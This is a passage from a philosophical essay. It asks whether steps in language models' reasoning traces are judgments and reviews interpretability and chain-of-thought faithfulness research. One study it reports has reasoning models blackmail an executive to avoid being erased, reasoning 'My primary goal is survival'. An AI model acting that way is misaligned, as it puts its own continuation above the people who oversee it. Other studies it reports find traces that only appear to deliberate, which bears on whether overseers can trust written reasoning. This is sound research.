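Levy and colleagues have a stronger case about long calculations. A forward pass can do many operations in parallel, but its fixed number of layers limits how many it can do one after another. Unlike the cache, a written token removes this limit by returning a result to the first layer. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the output's "depth" to 0.

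Given five cups in a row and a long list of instructions that each rearrange them, the obvious way to find out whether the cups end up in their original order is to work out the order after each instruction. Assuming a standard conjecture about computation, Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve this problem for lists of every length if it must answer immediately. It can if it first writes a number of tokens proportional to the length of the list.

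The proof builds on a more general result about circuits made of simple logical operations such as AND, OR and NOT. A suitably designed transformer can carry out one operation for each token it writes. Attention retrieves the operation's inputs from earlier tokens, the feed-forward network computes the output, and the model writes that output as a token that later operations can use. A transformer that writes T tokens can therefore simulate a circuit with T operations.

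Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem that asks for the final order. Without written steps, their accuracy was mostly around 20 percent, no better than guessing among five options. Transformers that wrote the intermediate orders and read them back did far better. Others, trained to predict the same intermediate orders without reading them back, did not solve the task well. So the benefit came from returning the results to the network, not merely from the extra information during training. Jason Wei and colleagues had earlier found that letting a model write a row of dots in place of reasoning was no better than having it answer immediately. This fits the theory, because dots add positions to the cache but don't return any results.

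Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that the benefit of written reasoning steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n. If it grows only as fast as the logarithm of n, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to n, the model can imitate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. If it can grow like n², n³ or any other fixed power of n, the model can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows like a fixed power of n.

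These theorems concern what a transformer could do with the right weights, which training may not produce. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use an idealized form of attention and a slightly unusual architecture. The theorems don't show that the intermediate results have to be in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews work on "looped" transformers, which send their vectors through the same layers repeatedly without writing anything. Given as many loops as a standard transformer has written steps, they can perform every deterministic computation that it can. The theorems depend on results going back through the layers, not on whether a person could read them.

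### Unwritten words in the middle layers

A problem as small as 17 × 24 may not need written steps. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered correctly without writing any steps. The intermediate results 21 and 42, and then the answer 49, became prominent in successively later layers. The absence of a result from a reasoning trace is therefore not evidence that the network never computed it.

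The researchers found these results with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the model's tendency to produce each token, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get a pattern of activations for each token that generally makes the model more likely to produce it at some point. When they apply the lens to a particular set of activations, it lists the tokens that those activations make the model most ready to produce.

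About 25 of these patterns are typically active at once. They account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, and they form meaningful lists only in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues argue that they work somewhat like the workspace in global workspace theory, since many parts of the network can use them.

The researchers chose the patterns for their effect on what the model says, so their effect on its reports is expected. The model also uses the patterns in its reasoning, which is more informative. Asked to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6, although neither word was in the text. Across 50 such questions, these replacements produced the corresponding answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent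 in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The researchers also swapped the answers directly to test whether the "spider" pattern simply contains some of the pattern for "8". Swapping the intermediate concepts had its effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the network used the concept of a spider to find the number.

When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China", the same replacement led the model to give China's capital, language and continent in response to questions about France, as one would expect if many parts of the network use the same representation. But in a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. The patterns for numbers worked poorly, so this evidence is weaker for arithmetic than for countries.

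Some processing doesn't depend on these patterns. After reading a Spanish passage, the model named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one, it named Victor Hugo instead. But even with this replacement, it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active patterns while Sonnet 4.5 solved math word problems. Its performance suffered much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. They infer that the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to keep in its workspace. This seems plausible, though written steps may also have helped by breaking each problem into easier ones. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that writing tokens and reading them back may itself be one way a model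 uses its workspace, allowing it to reason for longer but passing on little information at a time.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude has the whole architecture that the theory attributes to the brain. They found no clearly separate processors competing for access, and the broadcasting happens as information moves up through the layers, not through loops as in the brain. They also do not claim that all of Claude's reasoning passes through the workspace, since well-practiced behavior might bypass it, and they take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, comment on the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Their commentary is not a fully independent check, because Anthropic was still revising its report as they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

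The lens also has a limitation that matters for judgment. As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, it lists words without showing how the network combines them. If the list contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the network may represent that spiders have eight legs, or only the question of whether they do. Similarly, finding "340" in the activations at the equals sign would show that the number was available there, but not that the network had settled on it as the product of 17 and 20.

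## Experiments that change, remove or replace reasoning steps

Researchers can stop a model's reasoning trace at any sentence, change a number in it, or have the model regenerate the same line a hundred times. They can't do this to a person's inner speech, so traces allow more direct tests of what a single step contributes.

These tests bear on two hypotheses. The settling hypothesis is that some written steps do what a judgment does, so once "17 × 20 = 340" is in the text, the model uses 340 without checking it again. The input hypothesis is that no written step does this by itself. Either the step records something the network had already settled, or later forward passes assess it as evidence before the model relies on it. Both hypotheses concern the causal role of written steps, so neither assumes that models have beliefs.

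If changing a step changes the answer, that fits both hypotheses, as the example of the schoolchild who miscopies 340 shows. A more informative test is whether the model continues from a step without reconsidering it, as the settling hypothesis predicts. Another test is to insert a step that the model did not write. A model that checks inserted steps but relies on its own without checking them is treating its own as settled, whereas a model that checks all steps alike is treating the whole trace as evidence. If the activations had already settled the matter before the model wrote a step, that step was only a report of the judgment.

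Rechecking is hard to observe, though. A model may write "Wait, let me check" without this affecting its answer, and it may assess a step during a forward pass without leaving any sign of this in the text.

### When the answer stops changing

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on its final answer. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B on competition math, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They cut each reasoning trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the answer and its probability. They kept only traces in which the reasoning had clearly helped.

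The probability usually jumped instead of climbing steadily. In 3,119 traces by gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call this jump the commitment boundary. It came 13 to 23 percent of the way through the gemma model's traces and 43 to 68 percent through gpt-oss-20b's. The models kept writing after it, often hedging and rechecking, but the answer they gave when interrupted hardly changed.

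This fits the settling hypothesis, since the model seems to settle on an answer and not reconsider it. But a model may still have to work out its answer when it is interrupted. Suppose a trace has reached "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68". If the model has to answer at this point, it can add the two numbers in one forward pass and say 408. The researchers would then place the boundary at the second line, although the answer was not settled until they asked for it.

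Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b sometimes gave an answer with fairly high confidence (0.69 on average) that it later abandoned. This resembles both a person who judges one thing and then changes their mind, like Ralph in the undergrowth, and a contestant who guesses because time is up.

Scalena and colleagues also altered gpt-oss-20b's traces on hard math problems by shifting randomly chosen numbers by up to 5. The model kept its answer in 61 percent of runs when they changed 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary, compared with 95 percent when they changed the same share after it. When they changed 50 percent of the numbers, it kept its answer in 27 and 72 percent of runs, respectively. The researchers describe the reasoning after the boundary as "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer.

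The comparison is biased toward that conclusion. When the researchers corrupted the later text, the model could still read the intact earlier part. But they removed everything after the earlier part when they corrupted it, so the model had no other reasoning text to use. And if corrupting half of the later numbers changes 28 percent of the answers, the later text has some effect.

### Steps that the answer does not need

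Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps in eleven models. They altered the numbers in a step and checked how much this changed the probability of the model's original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. If a and b are the two changes in probability, the step's score is

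score = ½ (|a| + |b|)

Altering a step with the earlier steps intact shows whether the answer depends on that step when the rest of the reasoning is sound. Altering it when the earlier steps have also been altered shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the rest is unsound. Suppose altering "17 × 4 = 68" lowers the probability of the answer, 408, from 0.98 to 0.90 with the earlier steps intact, and from 0.30 to 0.10 with those steps altered. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.08 and 0.20, which is 0.14.

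On a standard set of math problems, nearly 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored almost zero (0.005 or less), compared with about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6, one of the largest models tested, and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron's traces, its accuracy stayed nearly the same, but it fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps.

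A calculation such as "17 × 4 = 68" seems likely to be a step that settles something, so these results are a problem for the settling hypothesis. But a low score shows only that the model could do without the step. If researchers change the 68 to 71 and the model still answers 408, it may have redone the multiplication, or used a 68 that remained in the activations just before the altered number. It may still have relied on the written 68 in the original run, just as someone who reads a phone number from a note may be able to recall it without the note.

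Zhao and colleagues also found a pattern of activations that differs between high-scoring and low-scoring steps. Without any change to the words, adding this pattern to a step's activations can make the model use a step it would otherwise ignore, and subtracting it can make the model disregard a step it would otherwise follow. The effect of a written step therefore depends on more than its wording. This recalls Munroe's claim that a silent sentence is a judgment only if it feels certain enough, but the experiment doesn't show that the pattern represents certainty.

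Much of this work follows methods that Tamera Lanham and colleagues used in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut reasoning traces short, inserted mistakes and reworded the text. They found that the answer depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others. The models they tested had no special training in reasoning, so newer results are a better guide to current models.

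Other early experiments found that models can reach correct answers after writing traces that are meaningless or unrelated to the problem. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained transformers to write a row of dots before answering. This let the models solve two artificial problems that they could not solve when they answered immediately, though they learned to use the dots only with detailed and specially designed training. Dots can't settle a question, so the benefit came from the extra computation at each position. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained models on traces unrelated to the problems, and the models still mostly reached correct solutions. Levy and colleagues cite this result as evidence that a trace can be useful even if its meaning to a human reader is irrelevant.

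These models had unusual training, so results from them are weak evidence about whether an ordinary model uses "340" as 340. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) provides more relevant evidence. The researchers gave a model written reasoning after deleting every sentence that declared the answer, such as "therefore the answer is C", and the reasoning still helped. When they substituted cues to a wrong answer, the model followed them only about 6 to 8 percent of the time. So the reasoning's usefulness did not depend on the sentences that most resemble judgments.

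### Letting the model write the step again

Changing a number in a model's reasoning produces text that the model might never have written. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this by having the model replace its own sentences. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ten math problems that it solved 25 to 75 percent of the time. For each sentence in 20 reasoning traces, which averaged 144 sentences, they had the model continue 100 times from just before that sentence. They then compared the model's final answers when it wrote a sentence with a different meaning with its final answers when it kept the original.

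Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects than calculations. When the researchers instead interrupted the model and forced an answer, as in the studies above, calculations had the largest effects. Bogdan and colleagues suggest this is because the plan often determines which calculation the model will do. For example, a conversion to decimal supplies the number, but once the model has written "Let me convert this to decimal", it would produce that number in nearly any continuation.

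They also identified attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. They call these "broadcasting" sentences, but the evidence shows only that many later positions attend to them. In global workspace theory, broadcasting means that many separate systems receive the same information. To test whether the attention mattered, they blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how this changed the model's predictions for later sentences. The results correlated only modestly with those from resampling (0.20 on average, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart).

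Sometimes a model repeats a deleted idea a few lines later, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace. They gave four reasoning models a fictional job handling a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive plans to erase the model and that he is having an affair, and in some runs the model blackmails him. Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model blackmailed him. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

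The same study includes an even clearer case, in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job candidate. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the candidate 99 percent of the time. But Macar and colleagues found that writing this sentence had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the outcome. The sentence seems to report a decision the model had already made.

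Even so, an inevitable sentence can still be a judgment. A person who sees a tomato in good light is bound to judge that it is a tomato, but that doesn't make the judgment a mere report of something earlier. Resampling shows where the reasoning could have gone differently, but the steps that settle questions may often be ones the model was almost certain to write.

### Steps the model did not write

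If a model uses whatever is in its trace, it should continue reasoning from a false step inserted there. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, using nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took correct traces on math, science and logic problems and changed each trace at one of five points. They used seven kinds of change, such as adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, or a correct step by another model. The model that wrote the trace then continued from that point eight times.

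The models usually recovered and answered correctly, especially the larger ones. The two strongest models still got more than 99 percent of the problems right after up to five wrong steps were inserted, with some reasoning between them. In undisturbed traces, about 15 percent of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. That share rose sharply just after an insertion, most of all after false or irrelevant text, and returned to normal within about five sentences.

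In one example, the problem involved placing a 5 in front of a two-digit number, and the inserted step correctly wrote the new number as 500 plus the original. The model replied "Wait, actually, that's correct", tried the formula on 23 to get 523, and continued. It assessed the step before accepting it, as the input hypothesis predicts.

This doesn't show that models treat their own steps in the same way. The models may have doubted the insertions because the style changed, or because most of the insertions were false or off topic. The baseline of 15 percent means that models sometimes question their own reasoning in writing, but usually don't. The test also included only problems that every model had solved, so mistakes were easier for them to notice.

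Rewording a trace had the opposite effect. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 7 or 8 percent, the continuation often became much shorter, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. The paraphrase kept the meaning but removed most of the hedging, so in these models, whether a later step reopens a question depends partly on how confident the earlier text sounds, not only on its content. In Lanham's older experiments, rewording had made little difference.

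Researchers can also underestimate the effect of a reasoning step if they insert text that the model would not plausibly have written at that point. Macar and colleagues call such edits "off-policy". In the blackmail scenario, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The model continued as if the inserted sentence were absent after about 25 percent of the handwritten sentences, but after only 11 percent of its own.

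That looks like the asymmetry the settling hypothesis predicts, in which the model relies on its own steps and disregards steps it didn't write. But in math the model ignored 32 percent of its own sentences and only 9 percent of the handwritten ones, so it doesn't always favor its own steps. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in math depends less on context. The model's own sentences may also have often fit what it was already doing, so that nothing needed to change.

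In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) tested more directly whether a model treats inserted words as its own. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. But when he also added a pattern representing bread to the model's activations before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and invent a reason for it.

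So the model's answer depended partly on stored activations, as in the lightning experiment. Researchers therefore have reason to be careful whenever they edit a trace, because the new words may not match the activations that came before them. But Lindsey's test doesn't show whether Claude would have relied on the word in its reasoning, since a model could disown a word when asked about it and still use it.

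### Answers that appear in the activations first

A probe is a small program trained to read a particular kind of information from a model's activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B would give to multiple-choice questions. They compared the probes with a separate language model that read the reasoning written so far and reported whether it had reached an answer.

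On MMLU, a general-knowledge test that mostly requires recall, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the answer stayed above 90 percent throughout. If the network had already settled the question, the written reasoning only looked like deliberation.

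On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy began near chance. For DeepSeek-R1, it then improved at nearly the same rate as that of the model reading the text. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the probe and that model was smaller than on MMLU but did not disappear. So the network apparently had not worked out the harder answers in advance. This agrees with *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which reports from a review of 20 benchmarks that written reasoning helps mainly with math and symbolic logic, and much less with questions that depend on knowledge.

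Boppana and colleagues also examined the moments when a model appears to change its mind. These were about half as common in traces where the probe was highly confident throughout. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 tended to write that it was reconsidering after the probe's prediction had shifted, which suggests that the text follows a change that has already happened. In GPT-OSS the writing tended to come before the shift, which suggests that it helps to cause the change. Neither pattern is secure, because the results depended heavily on how the researchers defined a shift.

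Studies of other models and tasks also disagree. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that, before Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B had written any reasoning, probes of their activations could predict whether they would call an external tool. Adding a pattern taken from these activations also pushed the models toward or away from calling the tool, so the activations influenced the decision rather than merely correlating with it.

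By contrast, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that GPT-OSS 20B's answers were much harder to read from its activations in advance than those of models without reasoning training, on all but one set of questions. Pushing its activations toward another answer rarely changed the answer it gave. The researchers suspect that reasoning training makes a model's answer depend more on what it writes.

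*Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to track a different kind of decision, made by models that can choose not to act. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68 during the first three-quarters of the reasoning, no better than a prediction from the text alone. At the end of the reasoning they scored 0.976. This suggests that the models decide late, though the paper points out that a probe at the end of the reasoning may just be picking up what the model has written.

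A probe can also find information that the model won't act on. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), researchers added a hint to the question that favored one answer. Using the activations at the end of the trace, probes could identify the hinted answer more than 86 percent of the time in Qwen and Gemma models, even if the trace never mentioned the hint. They could do this even when the model gave a different answer.

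The probing studies make it unlikely that traces are always reports of a finished decision. They provide less evidence about individual steps, because the probes target the final answer. A network that has not yet computed 17 × 24 may still have computed 340 before it writes "17 × 20 = 340", in which case the line reports an intermediate result that the network had already reached. A proper test of the settling hypothesis would probe for the content of each step just before the model writes it, and then check whether later forward passes assess that content again, but none of these studies did both.

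| Finding | What it shows | Hypothesis it favors |
|---|---|---|
| After one sentence, the model's answer rarely changes, even if it writes further checks (Scalena and colleagues) | Models stop reopening the question in any way that affects the answer, though being forced to answer may itself complete the work | Settling, weakly |
| Altering many steps barely affects the answer (Zhao and colleagues) | The model can do without these steps, but may have used them in the original run | Input, weakly |
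| Models can use dots or irrelevant traces after special training (Pfau and colleagues; Stechly and colleagues) | A trace can help without its meaning doing any work | Neither |
| Plans and doubts affect the answer more than calculations do (Bogdan and colleagues) | Calculations often follow inevitably from plans | Neither |
| Writing "Therefore, the answer is no" has almost no effect (Macar and colleagues) | Earlier reasoning had already determined the decision | Input, for such sentences |
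| Models question inserted steps and usually recover from false ones (von Recum and colleagues) | A written step does not settle a question just by being in the trace | Input, for inserted steps |
| Inserted sentences have less effect than the model's own on blackmail, but not in math (Macar and colleagues) | Models do not consistently trust their own text more | Neither |
| Claude disowns an inserted word unless earlier activations match it (Lindsey) | Treating words as one's own depends partly on stored activations | Neither |
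| Probes find answers to easy questions before the text states them (Boppana and colleagues) | Some reasoning comes after the network has reached its answer | Input, for easy questions |
| Probes find answers to harder questions only as the reasoning proceeds (Boppana and colleagues) | These traces do not just report a finished answer | Neither |

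## Whether the argument about inner speech carries over to reasoning traces

Carruthers does not appear to have written about language models, so applying his argument to reasoning traces is an extension that he might not accept. Adapted to a model, the five steps are:

1. A judgment that p settles whether p, with no further reasoning about whether p.
2. Writing "p" in a trace has this effect only after later forward passes have interpreted the sentence and combined the interpretation with something else, such as a representation that the model has concluded that p.
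3. So writing "p" is not the judgment that p.
4. The network does not broadcast the event that does settle whether p.
5. So the network never broadcasts a judgment.

Carruthers' own conclusion is about consciousness, but Step 5 leaves consciousness out because whether models are conscious is a separate and much harder question. Step 1 needs no change, since it describes what a judgment does, regardless of what sort of thing makes it.

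### Whether a trace is inner speech

Mann and Gregory (2024), in *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?*, define inner speech as internal representations with linguistic structure that an agent generates and can access. They looked for it in an OpenAI model from 2022 by asking questions that people would probably answer by talking silently to themselves. When they asked who the first man on the moon was and told the model to give only the last word of its answer, it replied "Armstrong". But when they asked for the last word of the second line of "Jingle Bells", it said "Bells", where a person would run through the line silently and say "sleigh". The model also denied that "shorten" rhymes with the made-up word "lorten", explaining that the vowel in one is "o" and in the other is "o".

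When Mann and Gregory asked the model directly whether it had inner speech, it answered yes. They consider the evidence mixed at best and remain very reluctant to attribute inner speech to a system they know to be an advanced form of autocomplete.

That model answered immediately, but a current reasoning model can write out the first two lines of the song, read them back and then answer "sleigh". Its trace has linguistic structure, and the model generates it and can access it. Whether the trace is internal is less clear, since developers can read it even when users can't, and Mann and Gregory would doubt that there is an agent. But classifying the trace as inner speech wouldn't settle whether its steps are judgments, because a person can silently run through "Jingle Bells" without judging anything. Calling the system autocomplete doesn't show that its written steps are never judgments either,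 because that describes how the model produces a sentence, not how the sentence is used afterward.

### Whether attention broadcasts a token

Global broadcasting involves both competition and wide availability. A written token is widely available. Once "340" is in the text, every attention head at every later position can read its stored keys and values.

But a trace keeps every token available, even commas, until the text outgrows what the model can take in, whereas a workspace holds only a few contents at a time. Attention heads may also give "340" almost no weight for hundreds of tokens and then retrieve it for the final sum. A trace is therefore more like a notice on a wall, which reaches only the people who look at it, than an announcement over a loudspeaker.

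Possible tokens compete when the program chooses the next one, since only one enters the text. But they are possible next words, such as "340" and "350", not the outputs of separate systems such as vision and memory.

Text comes closer to being broadcast when separate programs use it. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner argues that language models lack too much to be general intelligences, including lasting memories and stable goals, and proposes using them as the inner speech of larger systems. One of his examples is Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google in which separate programs describe the scene, detect whether an action succeeded and plan what to do next. They communicate by adding English sentences to a shared text. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted at why the attempt had failed, the system proposed finding a lighter one. Buckner suggests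 that a language model's sentences could coordinate many such programs at once, which would be much more like a workspace than one network rereading its own text.

Step 4 is also doubtful for an ordinary transformer. Carruthers contrasts silent words, which the brain broadcasts, with wordless judgments, which it doesn't. But the lightning experiment showed that a model's later passes can also read stored activations whose content isn't in the text. If availability is enough for broadcasting, the network can broadcast unwritten results too, at least to later layers. If broadcasting also requires competition between systems, the written words aren't broadcast either. In both cases, the contrast Carruthers relies on largely disappears.

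### Whether a token is like a sensory input

In his interview with Ayan, Carruthers compares understanding his own inner speech to understanding his interviewer. The comparison fits a newly written token fairly well, because "340" is the same input whether the model wrote it, a user typed it or an experimenter inserted it. In each case, the network has to infer from context what the number refers to.

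But the pass that reads "340" can also retrieve the activations at the equals sign, where the network computed the product. This is like a person hearing their own voice while still remembering what they meant. In his argument about the silent word "bank", Carruthers assumed that whatever interprets the word has no access to the thought behind it. In a transformer, the interpreting pass can use earlier activations, and Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" suggests that Claude does so when deciding whether it meant a word.

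The distinction between sensory and amodal states is also hard to apply to a model. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to the token's vector, so the input and what the network computes from it end up in the same list of numbers.

The comparison with the senses therefore supports only the claim in step 2 that later passes must interpret a written sentence. A student reading "17 × 20 = 340" in a textbook must also recognize the numbers before she can use them, but she does not have to ask whether the equation is true.

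### Whether the sentence acts directly

A model would be reasoning like the woman in Carruthers' window example if it read "x = 4", represented that it had concluded that x is 4, and used 4 for that reason.

Models can draw conclusions about themselves from their own text. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature was high or low. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and the network has no direct access to it. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and inferred from this plain, factual sentence that the temperature was low. At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and inferred that the temperature was high.

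The model wasn't always right, and Comșa and Shanahan didn't measure how often it was right. They count the correct answers as introspection in a minimal sense, because each report is accurate and the setting it describes helped cause the report. They don't count Gemini's claim that it had read a poem aloud several times while writing it, which they attribute to imitation of human writers. They also compare the hidden traces of reasoning models to the inner monologue that people describe when they reflect on their thoughts and feelings.

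The temperature case resembles Carruthers' account of self-knowledge, since the model infers something about itself from words that anyone could read. But Gemini made this inference because the researchers asked it to. A model doesn't obviously need to represent anything about itself to continue from "Elephants are the largest land animals" to "so they need a lot of food".

Training gives some reason to think that models usually make such steps directly. A model learns to predict text in which "x = 4" is mostly followed by lines that use 4. Buckner describes a theory by Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman that explains why writing out steps helps. Some training texts may mention a town and its river, and others the river and the sea it flows into, while none mentions both the town and the sea. If the model writes down the river first, it can get from the town to the sea through two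 connections it has learned. Neither connection requires a thought about who wrote the previous line. Later training can strengthen useful steps. Levy and colleagues point out that some methods reward only the final answer, so the trace can take whatever form helps to produce it.

On the other hand, models learn from millions of documents by people who disagree, which is why Buckner calls them "agent smoothies". To predict the text of a detective story well, a network should not treat a suspect's alibi as fact. It may therefore keep track of who claims what, and use "x = 4" partly because it represents the writer as competent and sure. This could explain why models in von Recum and colleagues' study expressed less doubt after a paraphrase had removed most of the hedging. But a confident tone may simply make the network more likely to use a line. The tone's effect would be mediation in the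 sense of step 2 only if the network used the writer's confidence as evidence in working out whether x is 4.

Researchers could test this by finding and suppressing the activations that represent the model as having reached a conclusion. If the model went on using 4 as before, the sentence would not need that representation to have its effect. For now, the direct route seems more likely for routine steps, partly because it requires less of the network. If so, step 2 is false of models even if it is true of people. A model also would not need the desire to keep its commitments that Frankish's account requires, since training would already have built the transition from one line to the next into the weights.

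The answer also depends on the system. Buckner thinks that building systems around language models could make the dispute between Langland-Hassan and Munroe partly empirical. Neural networks may turn out to interpret text easily, because they are good at converting one kind of representation into another. Or it may turn out that written sentences count as steps in reasoning only if other modules evaluate and control them.

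Tree of Thoughts, another system that he describes, has an evaluator. A language model proposes several next steps, the evaluator scores them, and a search program explores the promising ones. In a game that requires combining four numbers to make 24, this method succeeded 74 percent of the time, compared with 7.3 percent for GPT-4 alone. The system doesn't accept a proposed step until the evaluator approves it, so step 2 is true by design.

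### What else could be the judgment

If the sentences in a reasoning trace are only inputs to judgment, some other event in the model has to be the judgment. For people, Carruthers can identify the judgment with an unconscious event that prompts inner speech or follows it. In a model, the judgment might occur in the activations before the sentence, in the random sampling of its tokens, in the model's later processing of the sentence, or in the final answer.

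Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to look for judgments in a network's activations. He distinguishes standing attitudes, which a neural network would encode in its weights, from attitudes that are active at a given time, which it would encode in its activations, and he classifies judgments as active. But he stresses that finding a content in a network doesn't show what attitude the network has to it. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the network may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and even a complete proposition could be a goal, a belief or a supposition.

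So the 340 in the activations at the equals sign is a judgment only if the network goes on to rely on it. If an experimenter changes the written number to 350 and the model corrects it or continues with 340, the earlier activations may have settled the answer, though the model may also have multiplied again. If the model continues with 350, the earlier activations had not settled the answer firmly enough to withstand one contrary line. The probing studies suggest that models settle on an answer early more often with easy questions than with hard ones.

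The draw of the token sometimes determines what the model goes on to treat as true, as in the 391 example. But the draw itself does not respond to evidence, which affects only the probabilities the network computes beforehand. Tossing a coin is a way to choose a restaurant, but not a way to judge whether 391 is prime. If one token is nearly certain, the draw adds almost nothing. If two tokens are about equally likely, the draw turns a slight difference in probability into a plain statement, though the model may still cast doubt on that statement in the next line.

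Reading the sentence is the closest equivalent to the moment when, on Carruthers' view, a person accepts what they have silently said. When the model uses a cache, it processes each token fully only once. The pass that takes in the "4" of "x = 4" computes the keys and values that later passes retrieve. That pass could therefore be the single event that starts the model's reliance on the equation, even though hundreds of later passes can attend to the equation and could renew that reliance. Reading is an especially plausible candidate when someone else inserted the sentence, because the network had no part in writing it.

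A model's reading of a sentence in its own trace is not clearly separate from the sentence itself. If the network reads "x = 4" and uses it without assessing it, the reading is just how the written sentence takes effect. Carruthers made a similar point in 1998 when he argued that a silent sentence could be a thought even though it had to be understood first. The reading is an alternative candidate for the judgment only if the network could have read the same words and rejected them.

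Levy and colleagues note that a model generates the final answer it gives the user in the same way as its reasoning. If "x = 4" can't be a judgment in the trace because later passes have to interpret it, moving it to the last line doesn't make it one. The final answer may even play less of a judgment's causal role, because the run can end before the model uses it for anything. The answer is more like an assertion, which may report a judgment that the model made many lines earlier.

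The activations and the reading are therefore the best candidates, and which is better depends on the step. In some traces, neither may settle anything, because every later pass processes all the evidence again and could change the result. Calling the written steps "inputs to judgment" would then be a mistake, because there would be no judgment. The steps would only be the state of a computation, in Levy and colleagues' sense.

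### Four hard cases

A model solving 3x + 5 = 17 writes "3x = 12. Therefore x = 4." The word "therefore" is weak evidence of a judgment, since Macar and colleagues found that "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect on what a model did. There is better evidence if the model then calculates x² = 16, because it is using 4 as settled. If it instead writes "Check: 3 × 4 + 5 = 17", the case is less clear, because people also check things they have already judged. They may change their minds if the check fails, so being willing to revise an answer doesn't show that the question was still open. Better evidence that it was open would be that the model doesn't use 4 until it finishes the check.

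A model may also write a claim to refute it. To prove that x is odd if x² is odd, it might write, "Suppose x is even. Then x = 2k for some whole number k, so x² = 4k², which is even." That contradicts the premise that x² is odd, so x is odd. Until it reaches the contradiction, the model uses "x is even" exactly as it would use a claim it had judged true, drawing conclusions from it without checking whether it is true. Using a sentence directly is therefore not sufficient for judgment. The difference between supposing and judging appears only when the model reaches the contradiction, drops the claim that x is even and keeps the claim that x² is odd.

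Carruthers could use this case to support step 2, because he holds that interpretation determines whether silent words function like a belief or like a supposition. The network must register the word "suppose" and track which lines depend on the supposition. If it registers no such word before "x = 4", it can use the equation without restriction. But tracking which lines depend on a supposition is not reasoning about whether x is 4.

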